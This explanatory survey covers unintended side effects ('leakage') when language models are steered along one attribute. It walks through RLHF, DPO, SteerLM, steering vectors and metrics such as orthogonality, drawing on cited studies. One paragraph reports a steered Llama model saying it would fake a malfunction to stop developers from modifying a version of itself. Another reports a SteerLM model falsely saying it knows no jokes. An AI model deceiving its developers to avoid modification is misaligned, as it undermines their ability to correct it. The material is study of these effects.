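# Unintended changes in other attributes when a language model is steered along one

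## Steering a model along one attribute

Steering a language model means deliberately moving its outputs along an attribute, which is any property of a reply that someone can score. People who deploy a model might steer it to make its replies shorter, warmer, funnier or more cautious. The attribute they want to change is the target attribute, and the rest are off-target. Steering often changes some off-target attributes too. Researchers call this unintended change a side effect, a cross-effect or entanglement, and the word leakage covers all three.

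Asking a model to be concise can also make its replies seem less expert and less helpful. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the first message of a conversation, with instructions that named the topic and either added "Please be concise in your response" or did not. A separate run of a language model then compared the two replies on twelve traits, including expertise and helpfulness. If the instruction had left expertise unchanged, the concise reply would have won about half the time. It won 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for an "efficient" reply also shortened the text but lowered these rates less, to 37.8% and 33.8%. Some of this may be the judge's impression, since a short answer can be just as sound and still look less expert, but looking less expert is also an unintended change. People do use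 instructions of this kind, and 52% of the 342 agents in Cho and colleagues' survey of the research literature had a single style word in the prompt.

### How training gives a model its manner

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Lambert points out that ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an example token by token, whereas RLHF works on the whole response. The response's content, tone and length are therefore all combined in one score.

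No annotator supplies a "correct" reward. The data are pairs in which somebody preferred answer A to answer B, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible; Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write the loss as the average of −log of this probability for the answer that won. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the scale has no natural zero. More important for leakage, a comparison records which answer won but not why. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected a new dataset partly because models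 trained only on such preferences can learn to favor long answers whether or not the length helps anyone.

The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it without restraint ends up in odd places. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from a reference model, typically the one they had before this stage of training. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

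r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The log ratio averaged over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, which is zero when the two models behave identically. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the reference as a strong baseline that already encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour.

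This objective has an exact solution. Differentiate with respect to each answer's probability, require the probabilities to sum to one, and r(x, y) − β log(π/π₀) must come out the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends only on the reward.

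Suppose the reference model gives a detailed answer 20% of the time and a brief one 80% of the time, and the reward model puts the detailed one a single point ahead. With β = 1 the detailed answer's share rises to about 40%, with β = 0.5 to 65%, and with β = 0.25 to 93%. Now suppose the detailed answer also contains a factual slip that the reward model fails to register. The slip goes from 20% to 93% along with the detail. The KL penalty does limit how far the model moves, but it is a single price on total movement and doesn't distinguish a change in length from a change in accuracy. (Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so in practice developers approximate this optimum with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which takes small clipped steps towards higher reward.)

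Three other pieces of machinery come up constantly.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using a simple classification loss and no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term in Z(x), which cancels when you compare two answers to the same prompt. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the winning answers in the data were also longer, DPO is no more able than a reward model to separate the effect of length from other reasons they won.

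Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. The system draws N answers, scores each with a reward model and returns the top one, so the choice still depends on a single score. The user sets N, and no answer can become more than N times as likely as under ordinary sampling, so a small N steers the output fairly gently.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers or picks between them in place of a person, as in the experiment on conciseness. Judges are cheap but have known biases. Song's survey lists preferences for longer responses, for whichever answer comes first and for text from the judge's own model family. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) encountered the length bias in *SteerLM* when GPT-4 graded their model, whose answers averaged 1,906 characters against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Their model led its nearest rival by 74 points of Elo (a rating computed from pairwise wins)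 with GPT-4 judging and by 59 with human judges, and they infer that the bias was slight. The confidence intervals on those ratings are roughly 90 points either way, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 15-point difference between the two leads.

### Setting several rewards at once

A straightforward way to control more than one attribute is to train a reward model for each and take a weighted sum of their rewards. The developer picks preference weights w₁, w₂, …, which sum to one, and runs the same KL-penalised training with w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … in place of the single reward. Raising one weight steers the model along the corresponding attribute.

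Giving an attribute a weight of zero removes it from the training objective, so it can change as the model is trained on the other attributes. The same is true of an attribute that has no reward model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and found that training on any one of them alone tended to produce a model that did well on that reward but worse than the multi-reward models on the other two. In a summarisation task, the base model scored well on faithfulness to the source post before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on summaries that people preferred raised its two preference scores but lowered its faithfulness, which they attributed to forgetting.

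Two methods avoid training a new model for each setting of the reward weights, which takes a lot of compute. One, *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), trains one model per reward from a common starting point and then averages the models' parameters. With two rewards, the final network is λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, and the user can change λ after training. This works because, in the paper's experiments, the averaged network scored at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the two original networks' scores. These results cover only the rewards used in training, and the method does nothing to control properties that neither reward measures.

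Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses reward models to score every training example. The developers write those scores next to the question in the prompt, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce answers that match them. When the model is used, a formula converts the user's preference weights into target scores. In the version they settled on, with N rewards, any reward whose weight is at least 1/N gets the highest score in the training data as its target, and a reward with a smaller weight gets a proportionate share of the range. With two rewards weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the targets are the maximum for the first and 60% of the way up the range for the second. In their test with two rewards and five weightings, the method took 153 GPU hours, against 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for training a separate model for each weighting.

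### Asking for attribute scores

SteerLM, from Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, came before Rewards-in-Context and uses a similar idea, with attributes that people can recognise. They took a public dataset in which volunteers had rated each reply, kept seven of the ratings, and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They trained one model to predict the ratings, used it to label more data, and fine-tuned a second model to write the reply given the prompt and a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The user then chooses the numbers. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased average toxicity, as measured by an outside classifier, from 0.063 to 0.104.

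But the model learns which replies tended to carry which labels, and a label can stand for more than its name suggests. Dong and colleagues asked their model to tell a joke. With humour at 9, it told one. With humour at 6 or lower, it replied "I don't know any jokes", which is a refusal and presumably false. They present this as useful for a chatbot with a formal persona, and it may be, but somebody who turns humour down to get a drier tone probably doesn't want the model to refuse. This is only one prompt, so it shows that lowering humour can cause a refusal, but not how often it does.

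Wang and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 37,120 replies with human ratings from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raising the verbosity setting lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters. They reported only length for this test, so we can't tell whether the longer replies were as accurate. When they retrained without the helpfulness label, the score on TruthfulQA (a test of factual accuracy) rose from 0.5613 to 0.5754, while a general measure of helpfulness fell from 7.54 to 7.17. They read this as a sign that training for helpfulness alone can reduce correctness. The gain is about one and a half points on 817 questions, so I'd call the evidence suggestive.

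A model's replies may also fail to match the requested attribute scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM has no step that checks for this match. SteerLM 2.0 samples several replies and trains the model towards the ones that fit. Even so, a user may request a combination that rarely occurs in the data, such as very low verbosity with very high complexity, and the model then has to extrapolate.

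### Examples, instructions and activation edits

A cruder approach is for the developer to choose a set of answers, have them rewritten in the desired style with a chosen instruction, and fine-tune on the result. This also trains the model on anything else that changed in the rewriting, such as a caveat that was dropped when a reply became friendlier. *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a similar method, fine-tuning a small model on 361,018 conversations whose replies had already been shaped by a particular concept. One version put a written instruction for the concept before each question, and another used a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels. In both versions, the label names one concept, but the loss covers every token of the reply.

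Instructions are the easiest method to use but give the least control, because the user specifies a few words and the model fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanies them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found roughly the reverse of the conciseness result. Telling a model to answer as an expert made replies longer and deeper in expertise, but less clear and less direct. A single overall score partly hid this because the gains and losses offset each other. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested the kinds of instructions companies use. Answers deteriorated even when the instruction was to hedge with words like "may" and "might", which doesn't limit length or depth. According to the paper, the instruction blocks the opening the model learned in training, so the model doesn't produce the detailed answer that normally follows. The largest loss, 33.1% on a Llama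 model and 50.1% on a Qwen model, came from an instruction to use plain language. That instruction also banned technical jargon, so part of the loss was requested.

A steering vector changes a model's internal activations and leaves its parameters as they were. In contrastive activation addition, the common method as Cho and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes pairs of prompts meant to differ only in the target attribute, records the model's activations on each, and averages the differences to get the vector. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the attribute, and subtracting it weakens the attribute. The researcher chooses the pairs, the layer at which to add the vector, and a strength, usually written α. Pairs that differ in only one attribute are hard to write. Concise and expansive texts, for example, also differ in vocabulary, structure and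 probably subject, and the average includes any difference that is consistent across the pairs.

Measurements of these side effects can rest on very few samples. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a 30B model along a "concise" direction and got replies averaging 680 words at α = −1, 686 at 0 and 491 at +1, so the vector shortened replies when added but barely changed their length when subtracted. Accuracy went from 0.81 to 0.88 at α = +1, but with only 16 samples, that is a difference of one answer.

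*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) used a steering vector to make a Llama model less formal. One of the test questions was whether the model would fake a malfunction to stop developers from modifying an older version of itself. Without steering, the model chose "No" and explained that this would be deception. When steered to be less formal, it joked about being perfect and chose "Yes", although the researchers had set out to change only its formality. This is one illustrative transcript, so it is little evidence of how often such changes occur.

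## What counts as leakage, and how it is told apart from other errors

To call a change in an off-target attribute leakage is to claim that steering caused it, so the claim needs a comparison with what the model would have written otherwise. If a(y) is the score of reply y on an off-target attribute, the leakage into that attribute is

L = (average of a(y) over steered replies) − (average of a(y) over unsteered replies to the same prompts)

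Leakage is a change in an attribute that nobody was steering, so a formal reply to a request for brevity isn't leakage if the model's usual replies are equally formal. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies nearly this definition to several attributes at once. It averages the absolute change in a classifier's confidence across the unsteered attributes, so that a rise in one can't cancel a fall in another.

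Studies of rewriting often measure from the source text instead, which can give a different result. Suppose a model makes everything it rewrites slightly more formal, whatever the request. A request for a shorter text then appears to leak into formality when measured from the source, but not when measured from the model's output for a plain "rewrite this". The second baseline fits the definition above better, though users may not care whether the added formality came from their specific request or from rewriting in general.

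### Four things that can pass for leakage

Moving the target attribute too far or too little is an error in the target, not leakage, and every other attribute may stay the same. For example, a user might ask for a slightly warmer reply and get a gushing one, or ask for a much shorter text and get one only a sentence shorter. The user can usually see an overshoot and ask for less. Leakage is harder to correct by asking, because the user has to notice which other attribute changed and name it.

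Some changes follow from the request itself, so they aren't side effects. Halving the number of words in a text, for example, will probably also reduce the number of sentences and examples. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, a standard measure of reading difficulty, depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word, so raising it requires increasing at least one of them. If the text also becomes more formal, that could be a side effect, because the formula doesn't require it.

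Between these cases are attributes that usually go together but don't have to. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the entanglement of sentiment and toxicity may be partly inherent, because toxic text is usually negative. It contrasts this with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), where subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a result near "nurse", though nothing about being a woman entails being a nurse. Cultural values are harder to classify. When *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along one of two value axes, the other axis also moved, and the two axes are correlated across countries in the World Values Survey (r = 0.474). But that correlation means one axis accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Many countries are high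 on one and not on the other, so a request to move along one axis doesn't imply a request to move along both.

A real trade-off exists when no reply can have both properties. For example, a twenty-word answer can't contain a complete proof of a hard theorem, so failing to provide both is not the model's fault. To check for a trade-off, researchers have to look for both properties in the same reply. A model that got the sentiment right in half its replies and the topic right in the other half would average 50% on each without ever getting both right. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) therefore treats the share of outputs with both attributes correct as the true measure of joint control, and reports the averages only because other studies do.

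Finally, strong steering can damage the text in general. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) added a steering vector that makes a model favour the developer's instructions over the user's. At a strength of +5, one output passed the automatic instruction check even though its meaning was distorted. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can make a model less fluent on unrelated tasks, but it did not test fluency because its questions were multiple-choice. A useful check would be to steer along an unrelated direction at the same strength. If accuracy falls just as much, the drop comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with the attribute being steered.

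### Is leakage a fault?

The argument for calling leakage a fault is roughly that the user asked for one change, and the model could have made it just as fully while leaving everything else as it was. The other changes are therefore errors, and the user shouldn't have to accept them to get the one they asked for.

Any of these claims can be false, including the claim that the user asked for only one change. A person who tells a chatbot to "be expert" probably wants more detail, and a model that supplies it has followed the instruction well. Cho and colleagues found that replies written under "expert" were longer than neutral ones in more than 70% of comparisons, and it would be odd to count all of that extra length as leakage. They define a side effect as a shift that is both unintended and unexpected, and concede that "unintended" is subjective. They chose five pairs of styles to repair,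 in which the second style dropped by a statistically significant amount and, in their judgement, should have stayed the same or risen.

The objection is limited, though, because expertise usually comes with detail but doesn't require it. A structural engineer who says "Don't touch that wall, it carries the floor above" is both brief and expert. The loss of expertise under "be concise" is therefore not simply a consequence of the request. Shared meaning also fails to explain the wider pattern. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models, and found interactions that existing rules based on similarity between behaviours could not explain. Many of the effects were also stronger in one direction than in the other, but this is weaker evidence against shared meaning, because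 implications between words can be asymmetric too. For example, "expert" suggests "detailed" much more than "detailed" suggests "expert".

If a user asks for one attribute to change and says that everything else must stay the same, changes in other attributes can't be explained as a broad reading of the request.

The claim that the model could have kept everything else unchanged is harder to test, partly because "could" has several meanings. A skilled writer might be able to produce the clean reply although the model never does, or the model might produce it occasionally but not when a user asks. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce. In a large user study of text and image generators, people tried to make a model reproduce an output that had been sampled from it. All the models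 did poorly, although each target was feasible because the model had already generated it.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested feasibility in a different way and for attributes other than style. The test used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. One task was to raise a patient's drug dosage without being told the new dose. An agent that looks things up, works out a safe way to proceed and then acts typically scores 3 on both. Across the attempts collected for training from 27 model versions, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.25 and 1.39.

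The tasks don't force a choice between safety and helpfulness. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models on these attempts for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for both together. The changes fell close to a single line (R² = 0.77) on which every gain in safety came with a loss of helpfulness. Training for both at once produced another point on that line. A trade-off can therefore appear among trained models even when the data contain none. Plaut leaves the cause open. It may be DPO, the small amount of data for the combined objective, or some deeper interaction between the two properties. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters may also be unable to copy what GPT-5.1 does.

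The remaining claim is that the other attributes can be kept without weakening the target. Cho and colleagues tested it by trying to restore the lost style, either by asking for both styles in the prompt or by adding a steering vector for the missing one. On Llama 3, the "concise" instruction alone won 81% of comparisons on conciseness and 28% on expertise. Asking for both raised expertise to 71%, but conciseness fell to 48%, no more concise than with no style instruction. With the steering vector instead, conciseness fell to 37%. Cho and colleagues infer that seeming expert requires a minimum length.

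"Curious" and "empathetic" behaved differently. Asking for both raised empathy from 44% to 88% and curiosity from 82% to 93%. The model could be curious without losing empathy, so the loss can fairly be called leakage. The concise–expert pair is unresolved. Two light-touch repairs failed on one small model, but that doesn't prove that no reply could be both concise and expert, and the engineer's answer about the wall suggests some can.

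### Requests and replies as points in a space

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, turn these distinctions into numbers for one task, rewriting a text. They score each text on several attributes, rescale every score to run from 0 to 1, and treat the list of scores as a vector. Each request has three of these: the source text z₀, the goal z* and the model's output ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance by which the output misses the goal:

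steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

This mixes two mistakes, so they split the miss into a part along the direction the user asked for and a part at right angles to it. Write d = z* − z₀ for the requested movement, u = d/‖d‖ for its direction, and e = z* − ẑ for the miss. Then

miscalibration = |e · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖e − (e · u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the movement requested. Orthogonality is the sideways movement as a share of the movement that took place. (The name is confusing, since a high orthogonality is bad.)

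Suppose a user wants a text made harder to read but kept equally formal. With reading difficulty as the first coordinate and formality as the second, the source is at (0.3, 0.4) and the target is at (0.7, 0.4), but the model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). On the scales that Chang and colleagues use, the source reads at about US grade 6 and the user asked for about grade 10. The model's text reads at about grade 9, and its formality is higher than the source's by nearly a third of the scale.

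- The miss is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.32.
- The part along the request is 0.1 out of a requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25.
- The sideways part is 0.3, and the text moved by (0.3, 0.3), a distance of 0.42. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

Because the goal lies along the requested direction, the sideways part of the miss is the same size as the sideways part of the movement. Orthogonality is therefore the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, and that angle is 45 degrees here. The entanglement ratio in the cultural-values study is the tangent of the same angle. It divides the unintended movement by the intended movement and would give 0.3/0.3 = 1 for this text.

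The sine ignores distance, so a text that drifts to (0.33, 0.43) also gets 0.71, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. A text that moves in exactly the opposite direction to the one requested gets a perfect zero. If a model returns the source unchanged, the formula becomes 0/0. Chang and colleagues count this as no side effect, so a model can get the best possible score just by copying. Miscalibration exposes this, because an unchanged text misses the whole requested movement and gets exactly 1.

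When a request covers several attributes, orthogonality also rises if the model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for a text that is harder by 0.4 and more formal by 0.4, and the model makes it harder by 0.4 but leaves formality alone. The angle is again 45 degrees and the orthogonality again 0.71, but there is no leakage, because the user asked for both attributes to change and neither is off-target. Orthogonality therefore measures leakage cleanly only when the user asks for a single change.

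*Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, defined side effects as correlations between the requested goals and unrequested movement. That definition misses a constant drift. If every rewrite comes out more formal by the same amount whatever the user wanted, there is no correlation, but the angle still detects the drift.

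### How the models did

The test used four attributes that a program can compute, so that any error would come from the tested model and not from a judge. Reading difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid grade. Formality was the Heylighen–Dewaele score, which goes up with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and down with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity was the average length of a stretch of text before the ratio of distinct words to total words drops below a threshold, and length was based on the word count. Chang and colleagues scaled each attribute so that 0 and 1 marked the ends of the middle 95% of scores in a pool of 8,303 texts from news, Reddit, novels and television recaps. A shift of 0.1 is thus one school grade of difficulty or about 143 words of length, and the steering error counts the two as equally bad. That weighting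 is arbitrary, but combining several attributes into one distance requires some weighting.

The test used 64 source texts, sampled so that unusual combinations of attributes appeared about as often as common ones. Each text had 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and kept the fourth the same. A template turned the goal into an instruction such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Scoring sorted goals and outputs into the same coarse steps, so a model wasn't penalised for missing the exact number behind "slightly".

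The standard prompt also included the instruction "You MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text", even if the result sounded awkward, so the "be expert" objection does not apply to this experiment. Chang and colleagues also discarded broken output, namely refusals, endless repetition and rewrites unrelated to the source. They used an LLM judge to find it, and a person reviewed the judge's rejections. They discarded at most six of the 2,048 replies per model in the main results. However, the judge checked only whether two texts could be variations of the same one, so a rewrite with a wrong date would pass.

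Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Picking attribute levels at random gives 0.770. Larger models were better at moving the right distance but hardly better at moving in the right direction, and this pattern also held for the GPT, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Taken as a sine, 0.718 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which means about as much movement perpendicular to the requested change as along it. Movement in a random direction in four dimensions would have a median orthogonality of about 0.91.

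Three of the four attributes were requested, so an unknown part of the 0.718 comes from getting the proportions of the requested changes wrong. The figure therefore can't be read as the amount of leakage. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so the results may not apply to later ones.

The clearest sign of true leakage comes from requests to change reading difficulty that didn't mention formality. Chang and colleagues plotted the path from each source text to its rewrite for Llama 3.3 70B. The paths run from easy and informal towards hard and formal, so the model made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder.

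The same pull between difficulty and formality shows up when a request goes against it. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on requests that moved both attributes in the same direction, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535, about a third higher, on requests that moved them in opposite directions, such as harder and less formal. The largest models from the other families showed a similar gap. These errors include undershooting as well as sideways movement, so the gap doesn't measure only entanglement, but it is hard to explain if the model can control the two attributes independently.

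Correlations in the training data, where hard texts tend to be formal, explain at best part of why a model changes attributes together. In a small study, Chang and colleagues predicted each attribute of Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites from the source text and the instruction, then examined how the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, were correlated. Many attributes that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions in the residuals, which they take as a hint that the model adds some coupling of its own.

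When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge which of two versions was harder, longer, more diverse or more formal, its judgments matched the formulas on 84% of pairs for length, 73% for difficulty and for formality, and 67% for diversity. Guessing would match on about half. A reader may therefore not notice some of the leakage the formulas measure, and it is just as likely that a reader would notice leakage the formulas miss.

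### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Chang and colleagues tried ten prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, including ones that asked for a plan of edits first and ones that listed specific edits, such as joining short sentences. Removing the instruction to keep everything else unchanged and adding specific edits cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed close to 1 for many requests under every prompt, though it was somewhat lower when the prompt included that instruction. The instruction seems to make the model change less overall, including less of what the user wanted changed.

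Best-of-N sampling can test whether a model is able to produce cleaner replies. Chang and colleagues sampled N replies and used the steering error to pick the best one. If that reply is good, the goal was feasible for the model, and its single-attempt failure was a failure to select such a reply. With N = 4, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.673 and a median error of 0.404, which was better than the error from GPT-4.1's single attempt. Each further doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031. Because the selection relies on exact target numbers that a real user wouldn't have, these results are better evidence of what the model can write than of how to deploy it.

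Finding a clean reply shows that the model can produce one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can't. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a clean reply, 128 attempts will include at least one about 72% of the time, but at 0.1% the figure drops to 12%. The sampling did find replies with a smaller error, which supports the claim that the model could have done better but doesn't establish that it could have made the change with no leakage at all.

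### Training on the steering error

If better replies exist but are rare, reinforcement learning ought to make them common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests, with the squared steering error as a penalty. They kept only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them, so here orthogonality does measure leakage. They also trained two versions, each with only one half of the error as the penalty. They tested on 1,024 requests over 64 new texts, and the table gives the means.

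| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 replies, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error cut the error by 60%, and nearly all of the gain came from moving the target by the right amount. Chang and colleagues write that the trained model lags the untrained one on orthogonality, but the figures they give with that remark, 0.147 before training and 0.121 after, would be an improvement. In their table, 0.121 belongs to the untrained model with 128 attempts. The trained model has 0.160, which is slightly worse than 0.147 and fits the remark. With standard deviations around 0.3 over 1,024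 requests, the difference of 0.013 is about one standard error, so training does not appear to have changed the proportion of leakage.

The untrained model's orthogonality of 0.147 makes it look better than it is, because it returned the source word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases, and each copy scores zero. Its average miscalibration was 0.986, almost exactly what a model would get by doing nothing. Without the copies, its average orthogonality is about 0.17, close to the 0.160 of the trained model, which never copied. The trained model moves texts much further, and about the same share of that movement is sideways, so it produces more sideways movement in absolute terms.

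One rewrite in the paper shows how misleading orthogonality can be. The models were asked to make a news story much more informal. The untrained model copied the story, which gave it a steering error of 0.564 and perfect orthogonality. The trained model hit the informality target almost exactly by adding phrases like "all like super angry". These phrases lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33 and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, so nearly all of the model's remaining error of 0.267 was leakage into difficulty. Its orthogonality works out to about 0.43, so by that measure alone it did worse than the model that ignored the request.

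The results of training with only one penalty show why a reward has to cover both miscalibration and leakage. A model trained only to move the target attribute by the right amount more than doubled its leakage, from 0.147 to 0.366, because its reward didn't depend on the other attribute. A model trained only to avoid sideways movement reduced leakage to 0.025, but its miscalibration was 1.463, worse than if it had returned the text unchanged. It must often have moved the target far past the goal or in the opposite direction, since the angle score is zero in both cases.

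Chang and colleagues also gave the trained model requests to change both attributes, a type it had never seen in training. The table shows mean orthogonality for each kind of request.

| Requested changes | Before training | Best of 128, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction (e.g. harder and more formal) | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions (e.g. harder and less formal) | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |

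The gap between the two kinds of request shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But about nine-tenths of the narrowing came from the model doing worse on requests in the same direction, which had been easier for it. Its results on these got worse by 0.106, while its results on requests in opposite directions improved by only 0.013. The decline could still reflect more independent control, because the model's earlier habit of making hard texts formal helped when the user wanted both, but losing that habit should have improved results on requests in opposite directions by a similar amount. These requests also named both attributes, so the numbers measure only how well the model balanced two changes the user wanted.

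Individual rewrites can make a text more formal without making it harder to read. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read, the untrained model raised formality from 41 to 64 but also raised the reading level from grade 6 to grade 13, with phrases like "subsequent to the stroke of midnight". The trained model raised formality to 54 and kept the reading level at 5.8. It too used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Chang and colleagues chose this example because it had the largest improvement, so it shows only that such a rewrite is possible.

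In the original post, the writer mentions that a girl he likes was coming to the party. The untrained model's version calls her "the individual in question" and an acquaintance from high school. It omits that he likes her, a change that none of the four attributes captures.

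## Measuring the effect of each attribute on every other

The loss of expertise under "be concise" involves one target attribute and one off-target attribute. To see the wider pattern, researchers steer each attribute in turn and score every reply on all of them. They arrange the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered attribute and a column for each scored attribute. Each diagonal cell shows how steering an attribute affects that same attribute, which is the change the user wanted. The other cells show leakage.

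Each row of the grid shows how steering one attribute changes the others. Each column shows which kinds of steering change one attribute, so a company worried about its model's refusals would read down the refusal column. The grid need not be symmetric, because asking for brevity may affect expertise differently from how asking for expertise affects brevity.

### Twelve style words

Cho and colleagues chose their attributes from the style words used in the prompts of 127 papers on conversational agents. The papers were published between January 2023 and June 2025 and came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers. Sixteen words appeared in at least five papers. The researchers merged words of similar meaning, which removed "short", "caring", "professional" and "informative", and kept twelve: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious,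 polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient.

GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B replied to 200 opening messages, half of them requests that people had sent to chatbots and half everyday small talk. For each message, a model wrote five replies under each of 12 style words and one neutral reply with no style word. The paper gives a total of 12,200 replies, but by this arithmetic, 200 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 12,200 is the number for one model, and three models would have written 36,600.

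Qwen3-8B also served as the judge. It was given a styled reply and the neutral reply from the same model to the same message, in random order, and had to pick which was more expert, more polite, or stronger in whichever attribute was being tested. No ties were allowed. Each of the 144 cells is the win rate of the styled replies, and 50% means no change. The win rate doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a slight change that the judge always detects would score 100%.

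The instructions mostly worked, as the high win rates on the diagonal show. The off-diagonal cells fall into groups according to how the instruction changed length. Replies under "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" were usually longer than the neutral ones, with win rates above 70% on word count, compared with less than 21% for "concise" and "efficient". Length doesn't explain all the differences, since "concise" lowered expertise much more than "efficient" did, although both shortened the text about as reliably.

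Several effects are asymmetric. Asking for an expert made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (reported as 37.8% in one place in the paper and 34.6% in another). Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise naturally includes efficiency, whereas forced efficiency cuts the depth that makes someone sound expert. Asking for impartiality made replies slightly more concise (57.7%), but asking for concision made them slightly less impartial (44.9%).

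Some effects are harder to explain by the meanings of the words. "Empathetic" raised impartiality to 57.6%, while "impartial" lowered empathy to 40.1%. "Helpful" made replies seem both more efficient (59.0%) and more detailed (62.9%), even though the instructions "efficient" and "detailed" push most other attributes in opposite directions. Cho and colleagues think the judge may count listening and validation as a kind of fairness, and that helpfulness may link efficiency and detail. Or the judge may simply have preferred these replies overall and scored them higher on whichever attribute it was rating.

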